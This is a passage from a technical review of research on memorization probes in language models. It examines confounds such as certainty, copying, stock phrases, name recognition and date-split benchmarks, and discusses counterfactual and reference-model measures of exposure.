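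*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a cleaner comparison on made-up token sequences. Removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance-level prediction, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. A model with 3 billion parameters became much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance, so it must have had some other way to predict the sequences.

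*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes token induction heads, which models need for verbatim copying, from concept induction heads, which copy meaning and matter for tasks such as translation. Concept induction heads may help explain why five versions of a speech reworded with synonyms disturbed Slonski's memorization probe almost as much as five exact copies did.

Certain MLP neurons also respond to repetition. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, collected 1,000 texts from each of four models in which the model had begun to repeat itself. For each neuron they computed

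Δ = average activation after the repetition began − average activation before it

using the 30 tokens on either side. The neurons with the largest Δ became more active as the repetition went on. Switching them off reduced the number of repetitive texts by up to 25%. When the researchers instead activated them in ordinary text, a typical output finished its current sentence and then began to copy earlier ones.

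Hiraoka and Inui suggested that repetition neurons in the middle layers detect repetition and those in the last layers reproduce it. Doan and colleagues found less support for that division in Llama-3.1-8B. In their labeling task, switching off repetition neurons in the last fifth of the layers lowered performance on patterned strings by up to 60%, while switching off those in the middle layers had little effect.

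Copying often accompanies recall because many memorized texts repeat themselves, and both processes make the model certain. The model could produce the second occurrence of a chorus or refrain by copying or by recall. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100 tokens of web text twice in a row. During the repeat, one entropy neuron made the model much less certain than it would otherwise have been. Limiting that neuron to its average activation from the first pass cut the entropy by up to 70%. Disabling three induction heads brought the neuron close to its first-pass level, so its higher activation during the repeat depends on the copying circuit. It is unclear whether recall has the same effect on the neuron. If it doesn't, a probe could use the difference to tell copying from recall.

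Tighidet and colleagues found that entropy neurons also suppress copying from the prompt. They used prompts that contradict a known fact, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model can answer "France" from its weights, copy "Italy", or give some other answer. Switching off 12 entropy neurons in the small model Phi-1.5 changed 2.5% of the other answers to the copied one, compared with 0.3% for random sets of neurons. Of the answers that came from the weights, only 0.4% changed to the copied one, compared with 0.2% for random sets. The effect is real but small, and it was harder to distinguish from chance in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B.

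Copying can prevent memorization. In *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), researchers trained models on texts containing a secret four-digit code. If the code also appeared earlier in the training text, the models learned to copy it. When the prompt contained a new code, they always produced that one. When the prompt contained no code, the models couldn't recall the original, and a measure of how well they had memorized it stayed at its baseline.

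The simplest test text is an unmemorized passage repeated in the prompt. Random tokens are even less likely to have been memorized, but they don't resemble the prose that researchers use to train memorization probes. The two copies should be close together. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports that ordinary models copy random sequences less well as the distance to the original grows, even within the length they were trained on.

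A more direct test puts the two processes in conflict. Suppose the prompt contains Martin Luther King's famous line with "nation" changed to "village", followed by the original line, stopping just before "nation". Copying favors "village" and recall favors "nation", so the model's prediction suggests which process is stronger. A probe for recall should score higher when the model predicts "nation".

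### Stock phrases and frequent word sequences

Most models will predict "contact" after "please do not hesitate to". Thousands of letters and web pages contain this phrase, so a model can learn it without seeing any particular one of them. Given a familiar opening like this, the model applies what it has learned about which words tend to follow, and often predicts the next word confidently.

Whether a text counts as "in the training data" depends on how long the match must be. Liu and colleagues call a text an *n-gram member* of a dataset if at least one run of n tokens from the text also appears in the dataset. A new business letter is almost certainly a member for n = 5 but probably not for n = 50. A model can complete the letter's stock phrases from the short matches alone.

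*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) sorts memorized text into three types. Models *recite* sequences that occur many times in the training data, *reconstruct* predictable templates, and *recollect* other sequences that occur only rarely. The last group may be smaller than it seems. *Position* (2026), a review of research on how models change during training, concludes that when a model appears to have memorized a sequence after a single exposure, it is often reconstructing a template or a frequent pattern. Dentan and colleagues trained neural networks to sort memorized passages by type, and some of their schemes give guessable text its own class, which ordinary memorization probes lack.

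Common word sequences affect models well beyond boilerplate. *Lexical Popularity* (Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli, 2026) counted how often seven-token sequences from test questions occur in the training data of four Pythia and OLMo models. On a test of everyday physical knowledge, accuracy differed by up to 20% between questions with common and uncommon sequences. Replacing nouns and verbs with synonyms lowered accuracy by 16% to 28% on three tests of language use, though the meaning stayed nearly the same. Standard tests for memorization did not explain the models' performance.

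The synonyms were generally rarer than the words they replaced. This is a problem for any probe that uses paraphrases as control text, because paraphrasing a memorized speech usually makes its word sequences less common as well as removing the exact wording. A probe could then separate the two versions by how common their phrases are, rather than by whether the model memorized them.

A memorization probe can be tested on two kinds of text. One is a new paragraph made entirely of common phrases, checked against the training data to make sure that nothing longer than those phrases matches. The other is memorized text with very unusual wording, such as Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", which begins "'Twas brillig, and the slithy toves". A model wouldn't predict "toves" from general knowledge of English phrases. A probe that scores the paragraph high and the poem low is probably detecting common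 phrasing.

### Facts and familiar names

A model can complete "The capital of France is" by retrieving information from its weights, as it does when it recites a passage. But it can also answer a question about France that is worded in a way it has never seen, so fact lookup doesn't require the model to have stored a particular passage.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied how Google's Gemma 2 models recall facts about entities such as films. In a sentence about a film, early attention heads gather the words of the title into the activation of its last token. Later heads extract the relevant information, such as the director's name, and move it to the position where the model makes its prediction. These later heads attend more to the title when the model can recall facts about the film.

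The researchers also looked for a signal that the model recognizes a name. They asked it for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that breaks each activation down into a small number of active components, or *latents*, from a very large set. For each latent they computed

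separation = share of known names on which it is active − share of unknown names on which it is active

A few latents in the middle layers separated known from unknown names well across all four categories. In Gemma 2 2B, the strongest known-entity latent was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and an unknown-entity latent was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

Latents that detect familiar names resemble a memorization probe, which detects familiar passages. Famous speeches and novels often contain well-known names, while an obscure control text may have none, so a probe could learn to respond to the names instead of to memorization.

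Ferrando and colleagues also found that strengthening the unknown-entity latent made the chat version of the model decline almost every question, which suggests that the model uses this signal. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) casts doubt on that. Che and Li confirmed that the latents detect known names, with an AUC on new examples of 0.874 for the known-entity latent and 0.745 for the unknown-entity latent. Strengthening the unknown-entity latent also raised the share of unanswered questions in their tests, from 33% to 79%, but this pushed the latent far beyond any value it takes on ordinary text. When they set it to a high value within its normal range, the share rose by only 1.5 points, which could be chance.

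In another experiment, Che and Li asked about the same entities under common and rare names, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". Accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common names. Copying the whole activation from the common name into the question with the rare name recovered 10.6 of those points, but copying only the known-entity latent recovered none. The activation therefore contains information that helps the model answer, but this latent doesn't carry it. A probe could read a signal like this very accurately without detecting anything the model uses to recite.

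A model can also recognize a name without being certain of the next word. Many words could follow "Yesterday LeBron James", so newly written text about famous people tests for name recognition when the next word is hard to predict. To test for fact lookup, the text should require a well-known fact in unusual wording, as in "The star on my aunt's old map marks the capital of France, which is". Memorized passages that contain no names, such as some nursery rhymes, test for recall without name recognition.

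### Texts that separate the processes

Slonski's study partly tests three of the processes in the table below: certainty (periods inserted into memorized text), copying (exact copies of memorized speeches) and stock phrases (misclassified calls to action and disclaimers). Slonski reports no probe scores for repeated passages that the model had never memorized, for fact lookup or for familiar names. It is plausible that the last two would mislead a probe, but his results don't show this.

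| Process | High certainty? | Source in the prompt? | Single training passage needed? | Text on which it and recall disagree | Tested on a memorization probe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Usually | No | Yes, or near-copies of it | (for comparison) | (for comparison) |
| Certainty | Yes, by definition | Sometimes | No | A list counting up from an arbitrary number; a memorized text with several versions | Partly, by lowering certainty on memorized text |
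| Copying | Usually | Yes | No | The second appearance of an unmemorized passage; a memorized line after an altered copy | Partly, on memorized speeches only |
| Stock phrases | Often | No | No | A new paragraph made of common phrases | Partly, on phrases with high loss |
| Fact lookup | Often | No | No | A well-known fact in new and unusual wording | Only plausible |
| Name recognition | Not necessarily | Only the name | No | New text about famous people | Only plausible |

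## Differences between the texts a probe is trained on

If the memorized texts are older than the control texts or come from a different source, a probe can also score well by detecting that difference, without detecting certainty, copying or any other process that accompanies recall.

Researchers first ran into this problem in *membership inference*, the task of telling whether a given text was in a model's training data, regardless of whether the model can recall it. They call texts from the training data *members* and other texts *non-members*. They call a method for telling the two apart an *attack* because the task comes from privacy research.

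### Splitting texts by date

Few companies publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't draw members and non-members at random from the same pool. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a popular workaround, a benchmark called WikiMIA. Its members are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, and its non-members are pages about events from 2023 or later. A model trained between those dates can't have seen the non-members and has very probably seen the members.

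The labels are mostly right, but members and non-members are easy to tell apart without a model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built "blind" attacks that use only the text. The simplest one finds the latest date in a text and labels the text a member if that date is before 2023. With a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of non-members, it identified 52.3% of members, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack with access to a model. A classifier based on which words appear in the text identified 94.7%.

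Blind attacks beat the best reported results on all eight datasets that Das and colleagues examined, including some whose creators had tried to avoid the problem. One dataset used research papers from February 2023 as members and papers from March 2023 as non-members. Even with only a month between them, the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a tag from one conference's template. At a false positive rate of 1%, the blind attack identified 2.7% of members, only slightly more than the 2.5% identified by the best attack on a model. Narrowing the gap in dates therefore helps, but it also limits the test to a small part of the training data.

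Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, measured the same problem with a classifier that uses only word counts. It reached an AUC of 0.99 on WikiMIA, where the most useful words were years. It reached 0.94 on BookMIA, which compares older books with books published from 2023 on. Useful words there included "didn" and "wasn", because the two sets formatted contractions differently.

Such differences are hard to remove, as Meeus and colleagues found with books from Project Gutenberg, an online library of old books. The members were books that the library released before a certain model came out, and the non-members were books it released later. The dataset's creators had matched the two sets by original publication date, between 1850 and 1910. Word counts still separated the sets with an AUC of at least 0.97 (the paper gives both 0.97 and 0.997), mainly because the library had changed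 the standard text at the beginning and end of its files. When Meeus and colleagues cut the first and last 10% of every book, the AUC was still 0.89. The remaining clues included racist terms and old spellings such as "mediæval", both less common in the later releases.

This also affects anyone who wants to use a probe as evidence. Suppose a probe wrongly flags 5% of texts from 2023. A copyright dispute about a novel from 1995 depends on how often the probe would flag a novel from 1995 that the model had never seen, and texts from 2023 can't tell us that. In *Position: Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, the same three researchers and Gautam Kamath put the argument formally. The error rate that matters is

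P(the test flags x, over models trained without x)

where x is the disputed text. What researchers usually measure is

P(the test flags x′, over other texts x′ that this one model has not seen)

A test for whether a model was trained on a text x can have a very different error rate on x than on other unseen texts. Suppose that half of all models trained without x would give it a loss of 0 by chance and the other half a loss of 1, while every other unseen text always gets a loss of 1. A test that flags any text with a loss below 0.5 as training text would wrongly flag x in half of these models, but its error rate measured on the other unseen texts would be zero.

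### A probe trained on random halves

Probes on activations are more exposed to this problem than most attacks on outputs, because a probe can use every entry of an activation. An output-based attack typically reduces a text to a single number, such as its average loss.

In *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) kept such differences out of the probe's training. They collected texts that the model had not seen, either recent ones or imitations written by ChatGPT, randomly labeled half of them as members, and trained a copy of the model on that half. They then trained a linear probe to separate the two halves using the copy's activations at the last token, and applied the probe to the original model. Random halves have the same dates, topics and style on average, so the probe could not learn to recognize old text from the labels.

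On WikiMIA, the probe had an AUC of 0.698 with Pythia 2.8B and 0.681 with OPT-6.7B. The best output-based attacks reached 0.655 with Pythia and 0.658 with OPT.

The difference in dates can still affect these scores, because the test texts are split by date even though the training texts are not. Liu and colleagues used a fifth of WikiMIA to choose the probe's layer, which favors a layer where old and new texts look different. The probe may also have learned a direction for certainty in general, rather than for exposure to a particular text, because training on a text makes it more predictable. A model from before 2023 will be less certain about later events because the names and facts are new to it. A page written yesterday about a 2014 hurricane might therefore look like a member.

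Using the small model TinyLLaMA, Liu and colleagues trained one probe on Wikipedia text and another on abstracts of research papers. They tested both on WikiMIA and on their own benchmark, ArxivMIA, which uses abstracts from 2024 as non-members.

| Probe trained on | AUC on WikiMIA | AUC on ArxivMIA |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 0.743 | 0.518 |
| Abstracts | 0.732 | 0.571 |

The choice of test set mattered far more than the choice of training texts. Liu and colleagues point out that Wikipedia content has many copies online and abstracts have few, so a model should remember Wikipedia better. This is plausible, but WikiMIA also has the larger difference between its texts, as word counts alone give an AUC of 0.99 there and 0.60 on ArxivMIA. Either explanation could account for the effect of the test set.

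The paper's only test without a date split used a model whose developers had deliberately added benchmark questions to its training data. The probe's AUC was 0.540 on medical questions that appeared once in that data and 0.519 on common-sense questions that appeared twice. Liu and colleagues attribute the low scores to the small number of repetitions, and we'd expect a weak signal after one or two exposures. So these results don't prove that the WikiMIA scores came from dates, but they give little reason to think that the probe works without a date difference. Testing it on questions repeated ten or a hundred times would help decide between the two explanations.

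### What memTrace detects

*Neural Breadcrumbs* (Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues, 2025) reports an average AUC of 0.85 for a method called memTrace. The method computes summary statistics from every layer and passes them to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, rather than applying a linear probe to raw activations. In the version published in 2026, memTrace uses 2,085 such statistics for Pythia 1B. About 34% describe where the model's attention goes, 31% the certainty of its predictions, and 21% how much the activations change from one layer to the next. Because nearly a third of the inputs directly measure certainty, a rival signal to memorization, even a test on perfectly matched texts wouldn't show whether memTrace detects more than certainty.

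Some of the reported scores come from WikiMIA, BookMIA and arXivTection (a set of scientific texts), which split texts by date. The others come from MIMIR, a benchmark that takes its members from the training portion of the Pile and its non-members from the test portion. The Pile was split at random, but MIMIR leaves out non-members that overlap heavily with the training data. The table covers only the test sets on which Meeus and colleagues also ran their word-count classifier, so it omits arXivTection.

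| Test set | Split | AUC from word counts alone | AUC of memTrace, lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | By date | 0.99 | 0.79–0.94 |
| BookMIA | By date | 0.94 | 0.91–0.99 |
| MIMIR: GitHub | Random | 0.68 | 0.67–0.78 |
| MIMIR: Wikipedia | Random | 0.52 | 0.65–0.90 |
| MIMIR: PubMed Central | Random | 0.51 | 0.59–0.89 |
| MIMIR: Hacker News | Random | 0.50 | 0.71–0.85 |
| MIMIR: DM Mathematics | Random | 0.50 | 0.62–0.74 |

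On WikiMIA and BookMIA, memTrace has no clear advantage over counting words. Its results on Wikipedia, PubMed Central and Hacker News are much more impressive, because word counts are useless there and the output-based attacks that Makhija and colleagues tested scored close to 0.5. This looks like good evidence that activations contain a signal of exposure that the outputs don't reveal.

However, one of the seven models in the study was the 7-billion-parameter Llama 1. Meta trained Llama on the Pile's Books3 collection but not on the whole Pile, and gathered its own copies of Wikipedia and other web text. Whether a Wikipedia article is in the Pile's training or test portion is therefore almost unrelated to whether Llama was trained on it. On these sets, a method that detects exposure should score about 0.5 with Llama. memTrace scored 0.90 on Wikipedia, higher than with any other model in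 the study, and it scored 0.80 on PubMed Central and 0.85 on Hacker News.

MIMIR's overlap filter might make the members slightly more common on the web than the non-members, but that effect seems far too weak to produce an AUC of 0.90. More likely, the two sets differ in some way that word counts miss, or the researchers introduced a difference when preparing them. Meeus and colleagues warn that their classifier gives only a lower bound on the differences between two sets. Makhija and colleagues take the similar scores across model families as a sign that all language models reveal their training data in this way. Llama's score is a reason to doubt this, because whatever produced its 0.90 could also have produced Pythia 1B's 0.89 on Wikipedia.

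What memTrace detects depends on exact wording. Makhija and colleagues also tested their classifier on altered versions of texts included in MIMIR, in which the language model BERT had replaced about 15% of the words. With Pythia 1B, the classifier recognized only 14.6% of the altered Wikipedia members. A classifier that detected only topic or source would have recognized most of them. But replacing words also makes a text harder to predict in many places, so a classifier that relied on patterns of certainty would fail in the same way.

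The GitHub results have a different problem, because removing overlap with the training data made the labels cleaner but the texts less comparable. When Makhija and colleagues used a stricter version of MIMIR, whose non-members share less text with the training data, memTrace's AUC on the Pythia models rose from 0.67–0.77 to 0.81–0.85. They attribute the rise to a clearer difference between seen and unseen text. But Meeus and colleagues found that strict filtering also raised the word-count AUC on GitHub, from 0.68 to 0.86. So much code is copied that the non-members left after filtering are mostly unusual.

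### Matching the texts after filtering

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *OLMO-DETECT* by filtering non-members and then matching members to them. They used OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. For nine kinds of text, they collected non-members from the same sources as the training data and kept only those with less than 20% of their 13-token sequences in that data. They then searched the training data for an equal number of members with similar lengths and word frequencies and, where possible, similar dates and quality. On the resulting sets, a word-count classifier has an average AUC of 0.50, with a range within 0.48 to 0.52.

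Attacks do much worse on these sets than on the older benchmarks. The 15 attacks that need no labeled examples had an average AUC of 0.58, and the best of them, Zlib, reached 0.68. Zlib is one of the oldest and simplest attacks. It compares the model's loss on a text with the text's size after ordinary file compression. Repetitive text is easy to predict but also compresses well, so the comparison partly corrects for repetition. The best attack trained on labeled examples also reached 0.68, but only 0.61 on kinds of text missing from its training.

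The average combines very different results for different kinds of text. The better attacks had an average AUC of 0.86 on problems and solutions from purpose-built math datasets, compared with 0.59 on everything else. Repetition in the training data doesn't explain the difference. The web pages in the test appeared nine times each and had an AUC of 0.62, while one set of math solutions appeared only 1.5 times each and had an AUC of 0.74. The subject doesn't explain it either, because ordinary web pages and forum posts about math were no easier to detect than other text.

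Shi and colleagues also made a shifted version of the test, which kept the same non-members but drew the members at random. This changed the AUC of individual attacks by up to 0.42, raising some and lowering others. On web pages about math, the AUC of an attack based on the model's loss rose by 0.29, while that of Zlib fell by 0.31. A mismatch between the texts can therefore hide a real signal as well as create a false one. Something similar probably happened on ArxivMIA, where the loss attack had an AUC of 0.451 with TinyLLaMA because the unseen abstracts were slightly easier for the model to predict than the ones from its training data. Since the effect can go in either direction, correcting a probe's score by a fixed amount won't work, although statistical corrections based on the texts themselves, discussed in a later section, may do better.

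All of the benchmark's attacks rely on a model's outputs, so its results don't show how well probes work. A probe could score above 0.68 if activations contain information about exposure that the outputs lack. OLMo 2's weights are public, so researchers could run memTrace on the matched sets. A score near 0.9 there would be much stronger evidence that the probe detects exposure than the same score on MIMIR.

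### Probes for reasoning and memory

Some researchers have looked for a direction in activation space that separates remembering from reasoning. They label questions instead of passages, which creates a similar problem, because questions that require reasoning differ in many other ways from questions that require recalling a fact.

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared questions like "What is the answer of (5+2)*3?" with questions like "What is the capital city of the USA?" They recorded the activation at the last token of each question, just before the model starts to answer, and computed

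r = average h on reasoning questions − average h on memory questions

The vector r points from the typical memory question to the typical reasoning question. A new question's position along r shows which group it resembles. The researchers did this at each layer of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

GPT-4o scored each question in MMLU-Pro, a large set of exam questions, between 0 and 1 for how much reasoning it needs, and questions that scored above 0.5 were labeled as reasoning. The other questions were labeled according to the dataset they came from. Math problems from GSM8K and its multilingual version were labeled as reasoning, while factual questions from PopQA and humanities questions from a Chinese exam set were labeled as memory.

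"Memory" here mostly means looking up facts. Hong and colleagues define memorization as a failure to generalize to changed versions of a problem, which they distinguish from reproducing training data word for word. Their direction therefore couldn't serve as a probe for verbatim recall even if it worked perfectly.

The position of MMLU-Pro questions along r had a Spearman correlation with GPT-4o's scores of 0.84 on LLaMA3-8B and 0.75 on Mistral-7B, where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical. Some agreement is expected because the same scores determined which MMLU-Pro questions went into each group. More importantly, GPT-4o rated the questions without seeing how LLaMA3-8B processes them, so its scores can describe what a question seems to require, but not whether LLaMA3-8B reasons or remembers when it answers. We would expect a high correlation if r represents the type of question.

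Hong and colleagues considered whether r picks up superficial wording. They reply that the same direction separates the two groups in multiple-choice and open-ended questions, in different subjects, and in both English and Chinese. Physics and history questions that both need reasoning fall on the same side. This rules out a single word, answer format or language as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out question type, because the groups differ in question type in every format, subject and language. Reasoning questions more often contain quantities, need several steps and have an answer that doesn't exist until someone works it out. In any language, a model could represent that a question needs working out, regardless of how it then produces its answer. A later section describes a study that separates the type of reasoning from the format of the task.

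The best test would be a question where type and process disagree, such as a math problem whose answer the model has memorized. Hong and colleagues come close to this with GSM-Symbolic, which turns 100 GSM8K problems into templates and fills each one with 50 sets of new details, mainly different numbers. They changed activations during the model's run by

h_new = h + αr

A positive α pushes the activation towards reasoning and a negative α pushes it towards memory. Negative values hurt accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic than on the original GSM8K, and a small negative value (α = −0.05) slightly improved accuracy on GSM8K. Hong and colleagues suspect that the models had seen GSM8K in training and answered some of its problems from memory. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the altered problems in GSM-Symbolic are harder, so any disturbance lowers accuracy on them more easily. One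 of the four models was OLMo 2, and Shi and colleagues have sorted GSM8K problems by whether OLMo 2 saw them in training. Comparing the positions of those two groups along r would test Hong and colleagues' explanation while holding the question type constant.

Steering along the direction affects how well the models answer. Pushing LLaMA3-8B towards reasoning raised its accuracy on the reasoning half of MMLU-Pro from 24.2% to 33.5%, and pushing it towards memory raised its accuracy on the other half from 41.1% to 48.3%. The researchers chose the sign of α to suit each group and tuned its size on separate questions. These gains are substantial, but a direction for "work this out step by step" would also help with exam problems, whether or not the model had been relying on memory.

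Another of their results is weaker than it looks. They collected 184 questions that LLaMA3-8B answered wrongly and whose position along r disagreed with GPT-4o's score, and correcting the position raised accuracy from 0% to 21%. Accuracy started at 0% only because they had selected wrong answers, so any change that made the model answer differently would have got some right. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so random guessing would already reach about 10%. A shift of the same size in a random direction would be a fairer comparison than zero.

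Zhang (2025), in *Generalization or Memorization*, uses a similar direction in a method called dynamic mode steering. A linear probe estimates how much the model is relying on memory, and the method pushes the activation towards "generalization" in proportion to that estimate. To label the training data, Zhang sampled many answers to each question and measured how much they differed. Questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, counted as memorization if their answers were nearly identical, and GSM8K math problems counted as generalization if their answers varied. Zhang discarded the rest, including math problems that always got the same answer. The memorization examples therefore differed from the generalization examples in both their dataset and the consistency of their answers, so a probe that detected the dataset, math or certainty would fit the labels.

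With this method, the accuracy of Llama-3 8B rose from 62.1% to 68.3% on GSM8K, and its score on TruthfulQA rose from 55.4% to 61.8%. The gain on GSM8K is puzzling because the probe had learned to give GSM8K problems low memorization scores, and the method barely changes the activation when the score is near zero. Either the probe gave many math problems high scores despite its training, or small changes were enough to help. In Zhang's example of a corrected math problem, the model had doubled Monday's muffin sales instead of Tuesday's, an error that doesn't suggest memorization.

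## Labels based on known exposure

Labeling a passage "memorized" because the model predicts it confidently, as Slonski did, makes confidence part of the label. Testing on new passages won't reveal the problem if they are labeled the same way.

Labels can instead be based on whether the model was exposed to a text in training, which doesn't depend on how the model behaves. Exposure isn't enough on its own, because exposed and unexposed texts may differ in other ways, as they do in WikiMIA. The best designs therefore randomize which texts the model trains on.

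### Inserting passages at random

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) presents a family of language models with 1 or 8 billion parameters, trained for research on memorization. The researchers collected book passages, Wikipedia articles, biographies, chats and test questions, and randomly chose how many copies of each to insert into the training data. Most collections used 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, and the texts with 0 copies serve as controls. To keep these counts accurate, the researchers first removed 7,540 ordinary training documents that matched one of the texts. The inserted copies made up 0.08% of the smaller training set, which had 100 billion tokens. The researchers also trained "standard" models in the same way without the insertions.

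For pairs of sentences with the same meaning, a random draw decided which version went into the training data. This design balances dates and styles, and avoids the rarer word sequences that make paraphrases unreliable as controls. The inserted version should have the more common wording only about half the time, so a probe can't do well by detecting common phrases.

Even when passages are inserted at random, a probe may detect the model's certainty instead of memorization, because training on a passage many times makes the model more certain of it. Testing the probe on withheld passages repeated in the prompt would help separate the two, since the model can predict these confidently without having trained on them, and the texts stay comparable. Selecting only the withheld passages that the model already predicts as confidently as the inserted ones would work less well, because these would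 mostly be lists, templates and other guessable text, unlike the inserted passages.

The other concern is that models may store inserted passages differently from natural ones. Wei and colleagues never split an inserted text across two training sequences, although ordinary documents are often split this way. Their copies are also mostly exact, while a famous speech circulates in many slightly different versions, along with quotations and commentary. Reassuringly, their 1-billion-parameter models memorized passages from popular and unpopular books about equally well, even though other web pages are more likely to discuss the popular ones. The larger models memorized the popular passages only slightly better than the unpopular ones.

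### Models trained with and without a passage

A more direct way to measure the effect of exposure is to compare models that trained on a text with models that didn't. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define

mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

where accuracy is the share of tokens on which the model's top prediction is correct. To avoid training new models for every text, they trained 400 small models on each of three datasets, giving each model a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. Any one document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300.

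An announcement in capital letters scored 0.65, and a news report about a suspended student scored 0.28. An automatically generated article about stock options scored only 0.036, because models could learn its template from many similar articles. That article might well be labeled as memorized if the labels were based on confidence.

A low score doesn't always mean a model can't recite a text. If the training data contains a thousand copies of the Gettysburg Address, removing one changes almost nothing, so the speech would score near zero even if every model could recite it. To label such a text correctly, researchers would have to withhold all its copies together. The hardest texts, such as badly formatted pages, also scored low, because even the models that trained on them failed to learn them.

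The score is also an average over many models, while a probe reads the activations of one. A text with a score of 0.3 may be well memorized in some of the models and hardly at all in others. Researchers can't just subtract the activations of a model trained without the text from those of a model trained with it, because separately trained models generally don't use the same directions for the same information.

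### Comparing each token with a reference model

Training hundreds of models is impractical at larger sizes. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, use a single reference model instead. It should be competent at the same kind of text as the target model but have had less exposure to the passages under study. For each token they compute

ω = ln p_target − ln p_reference

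where each p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. A positive ω means that the target model predicted the token better than the reference did.

Their example is a training text that contains "Alice's phone number is 555-0142". The probabilities below are invented, and the table treats each half of the number as one token.

| Next token | Target probability | Reference probability | Target loss | ω |
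|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is" | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| "555-" | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 1.10 |
| "0142" | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 9.19 |

The target model assigns similarly high probabilities to "is" and "0142". Any competent model can predict "is", so that token's ω is close to zero, but only exposure could make "0142" so probable. The middle token has a moderate ω because American fiction often uses 555 for made-up phone numbers, so the reference model has some chance of predicting it.

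Zhang, Shang and Li checked whether ω tracks exposure by using *canaries*, made-up strings that researchers plant in training data. They took the tenth of tokens whose predictions improved most when the training data included the canary, and ω identified these tokens with an AUC of 0.99. This high score is not very surprising, because ω and the improvement in prediction both compare a model with more exposure to one with less.

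A test across models is more convincing. ω values from a pair of Pythia 2.8B models predicted which tokens exposure had affected most in Pythia 6.9B, with an AUC of 0.95. The target model's own confidence had an AUC of 0.48, no better than guessing. The researchers also tested both measures on predictable text that was not in the training data, setting each threshold to catch 90% of the true cases. Confidence wrongly flagged 16.5% of this text, while ω flagged none. They describe this test as exploratory, but it checks for the mistake a certainty detector would make, which is to treat predictable text as memorized.

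The choice of reference model matters a lot. In the test, an unexposed reference separated exposed from unexposed sequences perfectly, even when it came from a different random seed or had trained on entirely different data. A copy of the target model with added random noise reached an AUC of only 0.58, so disagreement between two models isn't enough. As the reference's exposure to the same sequences increased, the AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.49.

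### Why a high ω can be legitimate learning

A large ω on one token doesn't prove that the model memorized it. Zhang, Shang and Li call such tokens "candidates rather than certified memorized tokens", because the target may simply have learned more about language or the subject than the reference. Their average ω over any body of text is

average ω = (reference's average loss) − (target's average loss)

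so a model that is better in general has a positive average even on text it never trained on.

This concern applies to their experiments on Pythia. The target is the finished model, after 143,000 training steps, and the reference in one set of experiments is the same model after 2,000 steps. A positive ω therefore includes much of what the model learned in between about English, code and everything else. Across the twelve combinations of model and dataset tested, 47% to 94% of tokens had a positive ω, but the top tenth of tokens accounted for 30% to 89% of the positive total. On text from the Pile, tokens with a positive ω were also 7.7 times as likely as the others to be part of a 20-token verbatim reproduction.

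A reference model that finished training on similar data without the passages would be much better. Hubble's standard models are close to ideal because they have the same size and training procedure as the models with insertions.

### From ω to an activation probe

ω itself isn't a probe. Computing it requires a second model and the correct next token, and neither is available while a model is writing new text. Zhang, Shang and Li therefore use ω to find directions in the target's activations, in a method called *gated subspace steering*. They divide tokens into a high-signal group (ω above zero) and a low-signal group. They then look for a probe direction u, which reads the activation, and a steering direction v, which changes it. The best pair maximizes

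sum over high-signal tokens of (u·h)(g·v)

Here g is the gradient, which measures how the log-probability of the high-signal tokens changes with small changes in h. The sum is large when the probe responds strongly at tokens where a change along v would affect the predictions. To stop the probe from responding strongly everywhere, the method holds the average of (u·h)² on low-signal tokens at about 1. It also fixes the length of v at 1. A standard matrix decomposition gives the best pair exactly, followed by the next best. The number of pairs used is called the *rank*.

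The rank-8 probe directions separated memorized from non-memorized sequences with an AUC of 0.811 in Qwen3-0.6B and 0.929 in Llama-3.2-1B. At rank 4, the AUCs were 0.783 and 0.899. These scores are good, but the checks on ω don't apply to the probe directions. A direction chosen to respond on high-signal tokens could still respond to certainty or to a type of text, and the paper doesn't report the AUC for certainty alone on the same sequences. It also doesn't test the activation probe on the predictable, unexposed text that ω handled well, which would be an easy and informative addition.

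The same directions can be used to suppress recitation. When the probe's response exceeds a threshold, the method subtracts a multiple of v:

h_new = h − β(u·h)v

Here β sets the strength. With a variant that subtracts only the part of the response above the threshold, Pythia 6.9B recited 7.0% of test passages, down from 89.3%. But the variant also substantially raised the model's average loss on other text, by about 0.40 nats per token.

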